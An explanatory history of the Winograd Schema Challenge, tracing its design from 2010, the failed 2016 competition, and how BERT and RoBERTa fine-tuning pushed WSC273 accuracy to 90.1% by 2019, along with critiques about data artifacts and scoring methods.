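# How language models passed 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2019

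## The test and why it was expected to require common sense (2010–2016)

In November 2019 the language model RoBERTa answered 90.1% of the questions in the Winograd Schema Challenge correctly, as Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues reported in *WINOGRANDE* (2019). The test asks what a pronoun refers to, and its designers believed that only a program with common sense could do well on it.

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the test in 2010 to replace the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) criticizes the Turing test because a machine can pass only by pretending to be someone it is not, free conversation leaves room for evasion, and two judges can disagree about the same transcript. Programs in the Loebner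 competition, a restricted Turing test with five-minute conversations, relied on jokes and wordplay and avoided direct answers. Levesque wanted questions that any English-speaking adult finds easy and that anyone can mark.

### Winograd schemas

The challenge is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" mean the demonstrators, without changing the grammar. A reader knows that fear of violence is a reason to refuse a permit, and that a group calling for violence gives a council that reason.

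Levesque's own best-known example is simpler: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The trophy is too big. If the last word is "small", the suitcase is too small. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, and its two sentences are known as twins. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a retrospective whose authors include two of the test's designers, list six conditions that a schema must meet:

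1. The twins are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. Read on its own, each twin has a natural reading, and the pronoun refers to a different noun in each.
4. Simple rules about which words can go together ("selectional restrictions") do not settle the answer. This excludes "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" in the twin, because pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic.
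5. Counting which words occur together does not settle it either. This excludes "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", with "slow" in the twin, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear in the same texts. Levesque and his co-authors swapped the racecar for a delivery truck.
6. Both sentences sound natural, and people understand them so easily that they may not notice the ambiguity.

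The organisers pick one twin from each schema at random, and the contestant sees only that one. A program that always chooses the noun nearest before the pronoun would pick the suitcase in both trophy sentences. That is right for "small" and wrong for "big", so its chance of a correct answer is exactly one half. The same is true of any rule that ignores the changed word, because it gives both twins the same answer when their correct answers are opposite. Davis (2015), in *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, described the format as a "crutch" for whoever writes the test; the contestant just sees a series of pronouns that are hard to resolve.

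That guarantee is limited, however. In the racecar pair, the changed word is itself the clue, since "fast" suggests the racecar and "slow" suggests the bus. A program that counts words could get both sentences right without knowing anything about overtaking. Only conditions 4 and 5 rule this out, and they depended on the judgment of the people writing the sentences. Kocijan and colleagues later acknowledged that nobody had specified which body of text the counting should use.

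### From the test to common sense

The argument for the test has two premises. The first is that people use knowledge that is not in the sentence to work out who feared violence. Levesque and colleagues thought this "the only explanation that makes sense of our ability to answer". The second is that no surface cue separates the two versions of a schema. In one of their schemas, Joan thanks Susan for the help she had "given" or "received". The two verbs appear in much the same contexts, but the answer changes. They called a schema "Google-proof" if access to a large body of English text would not help much. If both premises hold, a program that scores close to 100% must have the everyday knowledge and be able to reason with it.

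The second premise was a guess about what statistical methods could do. For some doubtful schemas, the authors compared the number of pages Google returned for different phrases, but they cautioned against relying much on these checks. Counting phrases is also a very weak statistical method, so its failure on a sentence is little evidence that a method using the whole context would fail too.

Levesque and his co-authors preferred to claim that a program that answered correctly was doing something we would say shows thinking in people. The stronger claim was that the program was very probably thinking in the full sense in which people think. The philosopher John Searle had argued that a system could produce the right behaviour without any understanding. Levesque and his co-authors replied that a system able to do that for behaviour this complex would probably be too large to fit in the universe.

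They did not insist on a method. They thought explicitly coded knowledge was most likely to work, but if statistics over large text collections worked better, "so be it". This is in tension with their statement a few paragraphs later that systems using statistics alone would not be "conforming to the spirit of the test". In *On Our Best Behaviour*, a lecture about the challenge, Levesque (2014) asked what follows when "cheap tricks" produce a good semblance of intelligent behaviour. He answered that the science of AI should care about the behaviour itself and what it depends on. A test score shows this only if such tricks are not enough to pass the test.

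### Early warnings

Several researchers doubted that the test would require common sense, according to Kocijan and colleagues. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and one of the test's designers, predicting that "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" would solve the challenge without addressing understanding. Hofstadter liked Winograd's sentence but saw it as one type of difficulty among thousands, and feared that a prize would draw clever engineers to that type alone. Two months later Ed Hovy told Leora Morgenstern, another of the designers, that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. Dan Weld argued at a 2015 workshop that researchers would find a way to game any narrow test.

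After Morgenstern presented the 2012 paper, Craig Boutilier asked whether passing the test would be enough to convince its authors that a system was intelligent. His objection holds even if nobody cheats, because resolving pronouns may require only a small part of common sense. Davis conceded some of this in 2015, having found it impossible to write a schema that requires a sophisticated understanding of shape.

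Charles Ortiz, later one of the competition's organisers, was among those who suggested in 2013 that programs should have to explain their answers. Davis opposed the idea. In one schema, a sack of potatoes has been placed above a bag of flour, "so it had to be moved first". A person asked why "it" means the potatoes would say that they were on top, and that explanation is probably easier to fake than the answer. Judges would also have to grade the explanations, and simple grading was one of the test's main attractions.

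Davis, one of the test's designers, wrote that success by purely statistical methods was "extremely unlikely". If it happened, Davis would be disappointed but would still award the prize, and would be "ready to believe" that such methods suffice for intelligence generally.

### The 2016 competition

The only competition took place in July 2016 at IJCAI, a large AI conference. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that the software company Nuance Communications offered $25,000 to a program that scored at least 90% in each of two rounds and came within 5% of human performance. The organisers' website, Commonsense Reasoning, also listed prizes of $1,000, $750 and $500 for the three best programs that scored above 65% in the first round.

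That round used 60 pronoun disambiguation problems (PDPs), passages taken mostly from existing books and articles. They have no twin, so they are much easier to collect than schemas. Four teams entered six systems. The best score was 58%, by a system from Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, after the organisers fixed unexpected punctuation in the input files. On the original files, no system scored more than 48%. Some PDPs have three or more candidates, so guessing would score less than 50%. It would score 44% on the pool of 108 problems from which the organisers chose the 60. Nobody won a prize, and the second round, with real Winograd schemas, never took place.

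Kocijan and colleagues write that most of the other entrants had given their programs only the knowledge that the published examples required, and that these programs did no better than chance on new examples. Nuance later withdrew its sponsorship. From then on, researchers measured progress on published datasets.

### WSC273 and its relatives

Davis wrote most of the standard set in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day and producing about three schemas an hour. The work was harder than the designers had expected, and many promising sentences had no usable twin. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner", "he" is clearly Bill, but if "jealous" is changed to "pleased", "he" could be either man. The collection grew to 285 sentences with contributions from others, and researchers usually report accuracy on the first 273, known as WSC273. They test a program on all of these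 sentences instead of drawing one from each pair.

Four other datasets appear in the same literature, and scores on them are easy to confuse with scores on WSC273.

| Dataset | Size | Where the sentences come from | Twins | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSC273 | 273 | Experts, mainly Davis | Yes | Choose between two nouns |
| PDP | 122 | Books, newspapers and magazines | No | Choose among two to five nouns |
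| DPR (or WSCR) | 1,886 | 30 undergraduates | Yes | Choose between two nouns |
| WNLI | 849 | Winograd schemas and similar sentences | Not always | Judge a statement true or false |
| SuperGLUE WSC | 804 | Essentially the same as WNLI | Not always | Judge whether the pronoun means a given noun |

*Resolving Complex Cases of Definite Pronouns* (Rahman and Ng, 2012) introduced DPR, the easiest of these datasets. One DPR sentence has lions eating zebras "because they are predators", and "predators" is associated with "lions" in any large collection of text. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that six of DPR's training sentences are near-copies of sentences in WSC273. Anyone who trains on DPR and tests on WSC273 should remove those six first.

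WNLI is part of GLUE, and SuperGLUE WSC is part of SuperGLUE; both are collections of language tests. In a WNLI item, a program reads the councilmen sentence and must decide whether it follows that the demonstrators feared violence. WNLI's training examples overlap heavily with WSC273, but its test items come from schemas that the designers had kept unpublished. The true-or-false format also means that the baseline is no longer 50%, since a program that always gives the more common answer scores 65.1% on SuperGLUE WSC.

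### How well people do

Three human scores for the original schemas are in circulation: 92.1%, 96.5% and 86.5%. They measure different things.

The first figure, the average accuracy of a single person, comes from David Bender, who in 2015 gave 40 questions each to 403 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports nearly the same result for 21 volunteers, most of them not native speakers, who averaged 92% and 93% on two sets of unpublished schema halves, 178 sentences in total. Fewer than half of the participants chose the intended answer on three of the sentences, so the sentences themselves account for part of the shortfall. The organisers used both studies to set the threshold for "near human" performance at 90%.

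The 96.5% figure comes from Sakaguchi and colleagues, who used their own crowd workers. For WinoGrande, their new dataset, they counted the majority vote of three workers as the human answer, and they probably did the same for this figure. Voting raises scores. If each worker is right 92.1% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 3(0.921)² − 2(0.921)³ ≈ 98% of the time. Real mistakes cluster on the same confusing sentences, so the majority should score somewhat below 98%, which makes 96.5% compatible with 92.1%.

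The 86.5% figure comes from a footnote in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018). The 2022 retrospective by Kocijan and colleagues calls it anomalously low and says the method was not described, but the footnote and main text together explain much about the figure. Rudinger and her co-authors were checking sentences of their own, and added five published Winograd sentences to each task to screen out careless workers. They never did the screening, so 86.5% is the raw agreement of everyone who took part. Carelessness cannot fully explain the low figure, though, because the same workers agreed with the intended answers 94.9% of the time on the new sentences.

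Whether 90.1% counts as human-level therefore depends on which human score it is compared with. With 273 questions, a score near 90% has a margin of error of roughly 3.6 points either way, so the test can't separate RoBERTa from Bender's average worker. RoBERTa was clearly behind the human score of 96.5%.

### Language models, pretraining and fine-tuning

RoBERTa is a language model, a type of program that none of the 2016 contestants used. A language model assigns probabilities to words in context. Given "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown", a good model rates "suitcase" as far more likely than "sky". The model is a neural network, which is essentially a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers have it predict words in an enormous quantity of ordinary text. After each batch of predictions, they adjust the numbers slightly to make the words actually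 in the text more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answers are the words already in it.

Some models predict each word from the words before it. BERT, which Google released in 2018, instead predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. RoBERTa is a refined version of BERT, trained on more text and for longer.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model by continuing to train it on a much smaller set of examples of one task, with the correct answers attached. A few thousand examples can be enough because the model already contains a lot of information about how words are used. The designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge had not wanted this kind of preparation. Levesque and colleagues declined to supply training examples, and Davis urged researchers to work on pronouns in general, because a method that worked only on Winograd schemas would be "entirely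 sterile".

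## From near chance to 90.1% (2018–2019)

After the competition, the best published result on WSC273 was 52.8%, from Quan Liu's team, whose system had also scored highest in 2016. The system answered 144 of the 273 questions correctly, while guessing would get 136 or 137. Three years later, the best score was above 90%. Each question is worth 0.37 percentage points, so some of the gains in between were smaller than they look.

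| Method | Date | Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules applied to web search results | 2018 | 57.1% | 156 |
| 14 language models combined, no fine-tuning | June 2018 | 63.7% | 174 |
| GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, no fine-tuning | 2019 | 70.7% | 193 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on Wikipedia sentences and DPR | May 2019 | 72.5% | 198 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on DPR | November 2019 | 83.1% | 227 |
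| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | November 2019 | 90.1% | 246 |

### Searching the web for evidence

The 57.1% came from a "knowledge hunting" program by Ali Emami and colleagues. It breaks a sentence into search queries, looks through the snippets in the search results for evidence for each candidate, and uses fixed rules to turn that evidence into an answer. For the trophy sentence, a program of this kind might search for texts in which something does not fit and something is too big, and check whether the thing that does not fit is usually the thing that is too big.

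In their 2022 retrospective, Kocijan and colleagues call this the first system to beat chance on the whole of WSC273. Random guessing would match its score about once in a hundred attempts. Earlier teams had reported higher scores, but on questions they had selected. One such system scored 69% on its developers' selection but performed at chance level when other researchers tested it on a different selection.

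Programs that reasoned with explicit rules failed mostly at translating sentences into logical form. In 2019 Arpit Sharma wrote a reasoning algorithm that solved 84.2% of the full collection of 285 sentences when a person translated each sentence and supplied the background knowledge. The same algorithm solved fewer than half when an automatic parser did the translation. Language models avoid this step because they work directly on the words.

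### Letting a language model choose

Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, replaced the pronoun in each question with each candidate in turn, so that one version of the trophy sentence ends with "because the trophy is too big" and the other with "because the suitcase is too big". They used a language model to compute the probability of each version and chose the candidate from the more probable one. The method involved no fine-tuning, so it needed no labelled examples.

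There are two ways to do the comparison. "Full" scoring uses the probability of the entire sentence, including the candidate that replaced the pronoun. This puts rare words at a disadvantage: if "trophy" hardly occurs in the training text, the model may prefer "suitcase" whatever comes next. "Partial" scoring counts only the words after the candidate:

score(c) = P(words after the pronoun | words before the pronoun, c)

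In the example, the model compares how likely "is too big" is after "because the trophy" and after "because the suitcase", so the comparison no longer depends directly on how common the two nouns are. With one of Trinh and Le's early models, partial scoring got 56.4% and full scoring 53.8%, a difference of seven questions. Partial scoring was also better for every other model they compared on WSC273.

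The text used for pretraining made a larger difference. That early model had learned from old books. Combining it with nine others, trained on various collections of books, news and web pages, raised the score to 61.5%. Trinh and Le then ranked web documents by how many words and short phrases they shared with the test questions, and kept the top 0.1% as a new collection called STORIES. It held nearly a million documents, mostly stories in which several characters do things to one another. A single model trained on STORIES scored 62.6%, higher than the ten earlier models had scored together. Adding four such models to the ten gave 63.7%.

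Trinh and Le used the test questions, but not the answers, to choose the text in STORIES, which is somewhat awkward for a test that was supposed to be independent of preparation. The overlap was small, since even the best match scored about 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also found a web document containing some of the PDP questions and removed it. RoBERTa's developers later included STORIES in their pretraining data.

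Trinh and Le believed that their models had "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". As evidence, they compared the two versions of each sentence word by word, dividing each word's probability after the correct candidate by its probability after the wrong one. In 115 of 178 correctly answered questions, the changed word of the schema ("big" in the trophy sentence) was among the two words with the highest ratios. So the models were often using the right part of the sentence. But a model that had only learned that "big" often follows "trophy" would show the same pattern, so the ratios can't distinguish knowledge about fitting things into containers from knowledge of which words tend to occur together.

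OpenAI's GPT-2 raised the score to 70.7% in 2019 by using the same idea with a much stronger model. Without fine-tuning, it answered 19 more questions correctly than the 14 combined models. OpenAI pretrained it on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, without selecting pages for their similarity to Winograd schemas.

### Fine-tuning BERT

In *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on problems of the same type as those in the test, which the test's designers had discouraged. Their success surprised them because an earlier program trained on DPR had done well on DPR but much worse on WSC273.

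Their method matches how BERT is trained. They hide the pronoun and use the model to estimate how probable each candidate is in the gap. BERT processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a candidate such as "the suitcase" takes up more than one. The program therefore leaves one gap for each of the candidate's tokens and averages the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities. Without averaging, long candidates would nearly always score lower. Suppose a one-token name has a log-probability of −2.0, and the two tokens of another name have −1.5 and −2.5. The second name's sum is −4.0, but its average is −2.0, the same as the first name's score.

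During fine-tuning, the developers adjust the model to reduce a number called the loss. If c₁ is the correct candidate, c₂ the wrong one and s the sentence, the loss is

L = −log P(c₁|s) + α · max(0, log P(c₂|s) − log P(c₁|s) + β)

The first term falls as the correct candidate becomes more probable. The second adds a penalty unless the correct candidate's log-probability exceeds the wrong one's by at least β. Kocijan and colleagues tried several values and chose α = 20 and β = 0.2, so the correct candidate must be at least about 1.22 times as probable as the wrong one to avoid the penalty.

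Suppose that log P(c₁) is −2.0. If log P(c₂) is −2.1, the model already gives the right answer a higher probability, but its lead of 0.1 is less than the required 0.2. The penalty is 20 × (−2.1 + 2.0 + 0.2) = 2.0, and the loss is 2.0 + 2.0 = 4.0. If log P(c₂) is −2.5, the lead is 0.5, so there is no penalty and the loss is 2.0. If log P(c₂) is −1.5, the model gets the answer wrong and the loss is 16.0. Training therefore adjusts the model mostly in response to sentences that it gets wrong or only just gets right.

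DPR supplied 1,322 training sentences, minus six near-copies of WSC273 items. To get more, Kocijan and colleagues wrote a program that searched Wikipedia for passages in which the same noun occurs twice. The program hid the second occurrence and used the other nouns in the passage as wrong answers. In "The dog chased the cat until the dog was tired", for example, it would hide the second "dog" and use "cat" as the wrong answer. This produced about 130 million examples, and they kept a random 2.4 million as a dataset called MaskedWiki.

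Nobody had to label these examples, but their quality varied. Kocijan and colleagues checked 200 by hand and judged 45% hard, 45.5% easy, 8.5% impossible to solve and 1% processing errors. In one easy example, the model has to decide whether a singer or "syncopation" has a voice. In an impossible one, two golfers used the same type of putter, and the sentence doesn't indicate whose putter got a nickname.

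The table shows their scores on WSC273 before and after fine-tuning on DPR. GPT is the predecessor of GPT-2, and BERT-base is a smaller version of BERT.

| Model | Before DPR | After DPR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 55.3% | 67.4% |
| BERT-base | 56.4% | 62.3% |
| BERT | 61.9% | 71.4% |
| BERT, first trained on MaskedWiki | 61.9% | 72.5% |

Fine-tuning on DPR improved every model by 6 to 12 points. MaskedWiki's 2.4 million examples helped much less, leaving BERT's score unchanged on their own and adding three correct answers when combined with DPR. Kocijan and colleagues left the statistical significance of that effect to future work.

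MaskedWiki contains no twins, and a further experiment suggests that this matters. Kocijan and colleagues fine-tuned the MaskedWiki model on two halves of DPR, one with a single sentence from every pair and the other with both sentences from half the pairs. The model scored 66.3% with the single sentences and 70.3% with the pairs. Pairs probably helped because a model trained on them gains little by learning a rule that ignores the changed word, which is also why twins were attractive for testing. Still, the difference is only eleven questions, with one reported score for each condition.

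Kocijan and colleagues presented 72.5% as an improvement of 8.8 points over the 63.7% scored by the 14 combined models, but the improvement over GPT-2 was 1.8 points, or five questions. The 2022 retrospective by Kocijan and colleagues says Kocijan's system reached "what was close to human performance", but 72.5% is almost 20 points below the average of Bender's crowd workers, and no version of the system came near 90%.

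Kocijan and colleagues also applied their approach to WNLI, where no earlier model had beaten the 65.1% baseline. They turned each statement back into a pronoun question, with the other nouns in the sentence as competing candidates, and scored 74.7%.

### RoBERTa and the 89.0% figure

In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) set out to measure how much of the recent progress in language models came from new designs and how much from longer training and more data. They kept BERT's architecture and changed the training. RoBERTa learned from 160 gigabytes of text, compared with BERT's 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. The added text included news, web pages and the 31 gigabytes of STORIES. RoBERTa also processed about 16 times as many passages in total. During training, they hid different words each time a passage came up, and they dropped BERT's second task, judging whether two passages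 belonged together.

Liu and colleagues reported a score of 89.0% on the hidden test items of WNLI, which people easily mistake for a result on the original challenge. They reported no score on WSC273. They found WNLI's true-or-false format hard to work with, so they used the SuperGLUE version of the data, which marks the pronoun and the noun in question, and a loss with a margin from Kocijan and colleagues. The 89.0% came from an ensemble, which combines the answers of several separately fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa. Sakaguchi and colleagues list the same score for the RoBERTa ensemble on SuperGLUE WSC.

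An ensemble of XLNet, a rival language model, scored higher than RoBERTa on WNLI in the same comparison, with 90.4%. The paper also includes a RoBERTa figure of 91.3%, the median of five single models on WNLI's development set, a small group of examples that developers use to check their work. That is not a WSC273 score either.

### The 90.1% result

Sakaguchi and colleagues published two versions of their WinoGrande paper in 2019. In the July version, they fine-tuned BERT on WinoGrande and got 77.6% on WSC273. In November they replaced BERT with RoBERTa and reached 90.1%.

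Like Trinh and Le's model, the November model compares two complete sentences, but it does not score them by multiplying word probabilities. *Does the Objective Matter?* (2020), a comparison of training methods by Yordan Yordanov and colleagues, describes the procedure. The program puts each candidate in the pronoun's place and splits the sentence just before the candidate, so that one input is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because" followed by "the trophy is too big". RoBERTa converts the whole input into a list of numbers, and a small additional network turns the list into a plausibility score. The answer is the candidate whose sentence scores higher. Pretraining does not include the additional network, which learns to score plausibility from the fine-tuning examples, so the method needs a good supply of them.

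According to the abstract of the 2022 retrospective, "a number of" systems had passed 90% by 2019, but the paper's results table lists only one that did so on WSC273, the RoBERTa model of Sakaguchi and colleagues. The table's other scores of 90% or more are for PDP and WinoGrande, and the WinoGrande score dates from 2021.

### Where the gain came from

Both the model and the fine-tuning data changed between the BERT result of May and the RoBERTa result of November. The effects of the two changes can be separated because Sakaguchi and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa on DPR, which gave 83.1%. They list the earlier BERT system at 72.2%, one question below its published score. On these figures, the better model added about 11 points and the better data added 7.

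The July result is a rough check because it covers the missing combination, BERT with WinoGrande. The figure below for BERT with DPR is the one without MaskedWiki.

| | Fine-tuned on DPR | Fine-tuned on WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.4% | 77.6% |
| RoBERTa | 83.1% | 90.1% |

Replacing BERT with RoBERTa raised accuracy by about 12 points with either dataset, and replacing DPR with WinoGrande raised it by 6 or 7 with either model. So nearly two thirds of the gain came from a general-purpose model, and about a third from a dataset made specifically for this kind of problem.

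These numbers don't come from a controlled experiment. The BERT model in the DPR column filled gaps, while the WinoGrande models compared sentences, and Sakaguchi and colleagues revised their dataset between July and November. The way a model is used also matters. Pengcheng He and colleagues got 75.1% with BERT and DPR by combining two methods, which reduces RoBERTa's advantage on DPR to 8 points. WinoGrande is also more than twenty times the size of DPR, so its contribution could come from the number of examples, their variety or their quality.

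It is also unclear which of the changes in RoBERTa's training helped with pronouns. Liu and colleagues measured them separately on MNLI, a large test of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT scored 86.6% on it, and RoBERTa scored 89.0% when trained on roughly the same text. Adding more text raised RoBERTa's score to 89.3%, and training for longer raised it to 90.2%. If the same is true of pronouns, most of the improvement came from the training procedure and comparatively little from the extra text, including STORIES. But MNLI is a different task, and Trinh and Le had found STORIES unusually useful for the Winograd Schema Challenge.

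### How precise is 90.1%?

RoBERTa got 246 questions right and 27 wrong. If the 273 questions are a sample from a larger set of similar ones, the standard error of the score is √(0.901 × 0.099 / 273), or about 1.8 percentage points. Wilson's method, which suits proportions close to 100%, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 93%. This interval includes the lower of the two higher human scores, 92.1%, but not the 96.5%. The calculation assumes the questions are independent, which is only approximately true of twins.

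The same uncertainty affects the steps leading up to the result. The 7 points between DPR and WinoGrande amount to 19 questions, and if the two scores came from separate samples, the margin of error on the difference would be almost 6 points either way. WinoGrande very probably helped, but it is uncertain how much. The gain of 11 or 12 points from RoBERTa is more certain.

RoBERTa gave 246 correct answers, the minimum needed to reach 90%. With one more mistake, it would have scored 89.7%.

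## Claims that the scores came from flaws in the data and the scoring (2018–2021)

While scores on WSC273 were rising, several groups argued that the gains came from shortcuts in the sentences, the way researchers scored the answers, or the training examples. Two groups tested RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande, the combination that scored 90.1%. The others worked with different models or datasets, so their findings apply to that result only indirectly.

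### Word association and switched candidates

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, checked how well the challenge's designers had followed their own rule against sentences that can be solved by word association. They showed three people only the two candidate answers and the clause containing the pronoun, and asked whether one candidate was strongly associated with the clause and the other not at all. All three said yes for 37 of the 273 sentences, or 13.6%. In one of these, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees, so a program can choose the roof without using the rest of the passage.

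They also found 131 switchable items, which still make sense when the candidates trade places. In one, Emma sees that Janie is open but doesn't pass her the ball. Switching the names should also switch the right answer. "Consistency" is the share of these items on which a program changes its answer after the switch, and random guessing would give 50%.

| System | Associative items | Non-associative items | Switchable items, original | Switchable items, switched | Consistency |
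|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 combined language models | 83.8% | 60.6% | 63.4% | 53.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT-2 (largest version tested) | 91.9% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on MaskedWiki and DPR | 75.7% | 72.0% | 73.2% | 71.0% | 55.0% |

Trinh and Le's combination of 14 models did far better on associative items than on the rest, and fell almost to chance on switched sentences. Trichelair and colleagues concluded that problems with the experimental setup explained most of the recent gains. They also objected that the test was too small. If ten programs guess at random, there is more than a one-in-three chance that at least one of them scores above 55%. Luck is therefore a serious worry for a score of 57%, but not for one of 90%. In the 2022 retrospective, Kocijan and colleagues replied that even 100 questions are plenty to tell a program at 50% from a person at 95%.

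The last row of the table, from the 2019 paper by Kocijan and colleagues, is evidence that word association does not fully explain the scores. Their BERT model got 27 more non-associative items right than the 14 combined models did, and three fewer associative ones.

BERT still had trouble when the two nouns were switched. Its accuracy barely changed, but its consistency was only 55%. A consistent program gets both versions of an item right or both wrong, so the published percentages imply that BERT got both right on 65 of the 131 items and both wrong on seven. On the other 59, it chose the same noun before and after the switch.

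Associative items can't have raised RoBERTa's 90.1% score by much. Even if it answered all 37 of them correctly, it must have answered 209 of the other 236 correctly, or 88.6%.

### How Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that people who write many test sentences repeat patterns without noticing, and that nobody can spot these patterns by reading one sentence at a time. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk $0.40 for each pair of twin sentences. To keep the topics varied, each pair had to include a word that the worker picked from a randomly assigned WikiHow article. This produced 77,000 questions. Three other workers checked each one, and about 53,000 passed. To pass, a question needed most of the checkers to choose the intended answer, and they had to agree that it was unambiguous and that the words around the pronoun didn't give the answer away.

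An algorithm called AFLite then looked for patterns that the checkers had missed:

1. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and discarded those questions.
2. They used this model to turn each remaining question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
3. They trained 64 linear classifiers, each on a different random sample of 10,000 embeddings. A linear classifier just adds up the numbers with different weights, so it can pick up only simple patterns.
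4. Each classifier predicted the answers to the questions outside its own sample. A question's score is the share of these predictions that were correct. If 50 classifiers made a prediction for a question and 40 were right, its score is 0.8.
5. They removed the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores were at least 0.75, and went back to step 3. They stopped when fewer than 500 questions qualified.

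This left 12,282 questions, which they split into 9,248 for training, 1,267 for development and 1,767 for testing. They added the 31,690 removed questions to the training set only, which brought it to 40,938.

In one pair of sentences that AFLite removed, William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is very weak in one sentence and very strong in the other. The unflattering word describes the person who is doing worse. Many of the workers' sentences follow this pattern, which counting individual words does not reveal. But a person could also answer by knowing that climbing takes strength, and AFLite cannot distinguish a shortcut from common sense that RoBERTa handles easily.

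### Two readings of the lower score

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the WinoGrande test questions, while the majority vote of three people scored 94.0%. When fine-tuned on DPR instead, RoBERTa scored 58.9% on WinoGrande, although it had scored 83.1% on WSC273 with the same fine-tuning. Sakaguchi and colleagues saw this as a sign that artifacts might have inflated scores on the older tests, and they advised readers to take their own 90.1% "with a grain of salt". They left open how much of the improvement came from artifacts.

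The other reading is that WinoGrande is a different and noisier test. AFLite removes questions that are easy for RoBERTa, so RoBERTa will do worse on what remains. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied a version of AFLite to four other datasets and tested 18 models. Scores fell most for models that shared their pretraining with the model used for filtering. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of questions whose answers people disagreed about. But disagreement can explain only a small part of the gap on WinoGrande, since people still scored 94.0%.

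Some of the questions are bad. In one example from the 2022 retrospective, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the blank "were square", which states the answer. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) removed 82 of the 1,267 development questions for faults such as bad grammar or answers that can be guessed from word association. AFLite also often removed one twin and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the filtered questions had lost their twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. Without their twins, those questions are no longer protected against one-sided clues.

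A footnote in the WinoGrande paper reports that RoBERTa did no better than chance when fine-tuned on only the 9,248 filtered training questions. It scored 74.7% when fine-tuned on 10,234 questions from the full training set, most of which AFLite had rejected. If the rejected questions taught only shortcuts, they should not help this much on a test without those shortcuts. Either they also teach something useful, or the filter left some shortcuts in the test.

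Sakaguchi and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on COPA, in which a model reads a short statement and picks its more likely cause or effect from two sentences. RoBERTa scored 86.4% after fine-tuning on COPA alone and 90.6% when they fine-tuned it on WinoGrande first. They took this as evidence that models learn common sense from WinoGrande that carries over to other tasks. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because they couldn't reproduce RoBERTa's higher COPA score on the SuperGLUE leaderboard. COPA also has artifacts, but they probably don't explain the gain. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) reports that BERT exploits them but RoBERTa does not appear to.

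### Task formalization

The same model can get very different scores depending on how researchers present the problem, a choice known as task formalization. *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (Haokun Liu et al., 2020) measured this effect on SuperGLUE WSC. In the benchmark's baseline method, the model classifies whether the pronoun refers to one marked noun. In the method behind RoBERTa's 89.0%, software first finds the other nouns in the sentence, and the model then scores every noun, including the marked one, as a replacement for the pronoun.

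They compared these two methods and four others, with 60 training runs for each. Switching from the first method to the second, with the same pretrained models, raised accuracy on the validation questions by 21.1 points for RoBERTa and 10.5 for BERT. Part of the improvement came from elimination, because a model that can't tell whether "he" is Jim may still rate Jim above Kevin.

The 21-point gap was measured on only 104 validation questions. On the 146 test questions, the same two methods scored 80% and 86%, a gap of about 6 points. The finding applies mainly to SuperGLUE WSC, because on WSC273 every program chooses between two given nouns, so elimination is part of the test. The 90.1% model compared complete sentences instead of using either method, and that approach scored only 77% on the SuperGLUE test questions.

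### Paired scoring

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made the broadest case against the scores in *Back to Square One*. They attributed the high scores to lenient scoring, artifacts in the data, and knowledge that models pick up from large training sets.

"Back to Square One" (2021) proposed stricter scoring that gives credit only when a model answers both sentences in a pair correctly. This lowers the score expected from guessing from 50% to 25%, and any rule that ignores the changed word scores zero. The 90.1% model made 27 mistakes on WSC273, which has about 136 pairs. Those mistakes could affect as few as 14 pairs or as many as 27, so the model would score between about 80% and 90% under the stricter method.

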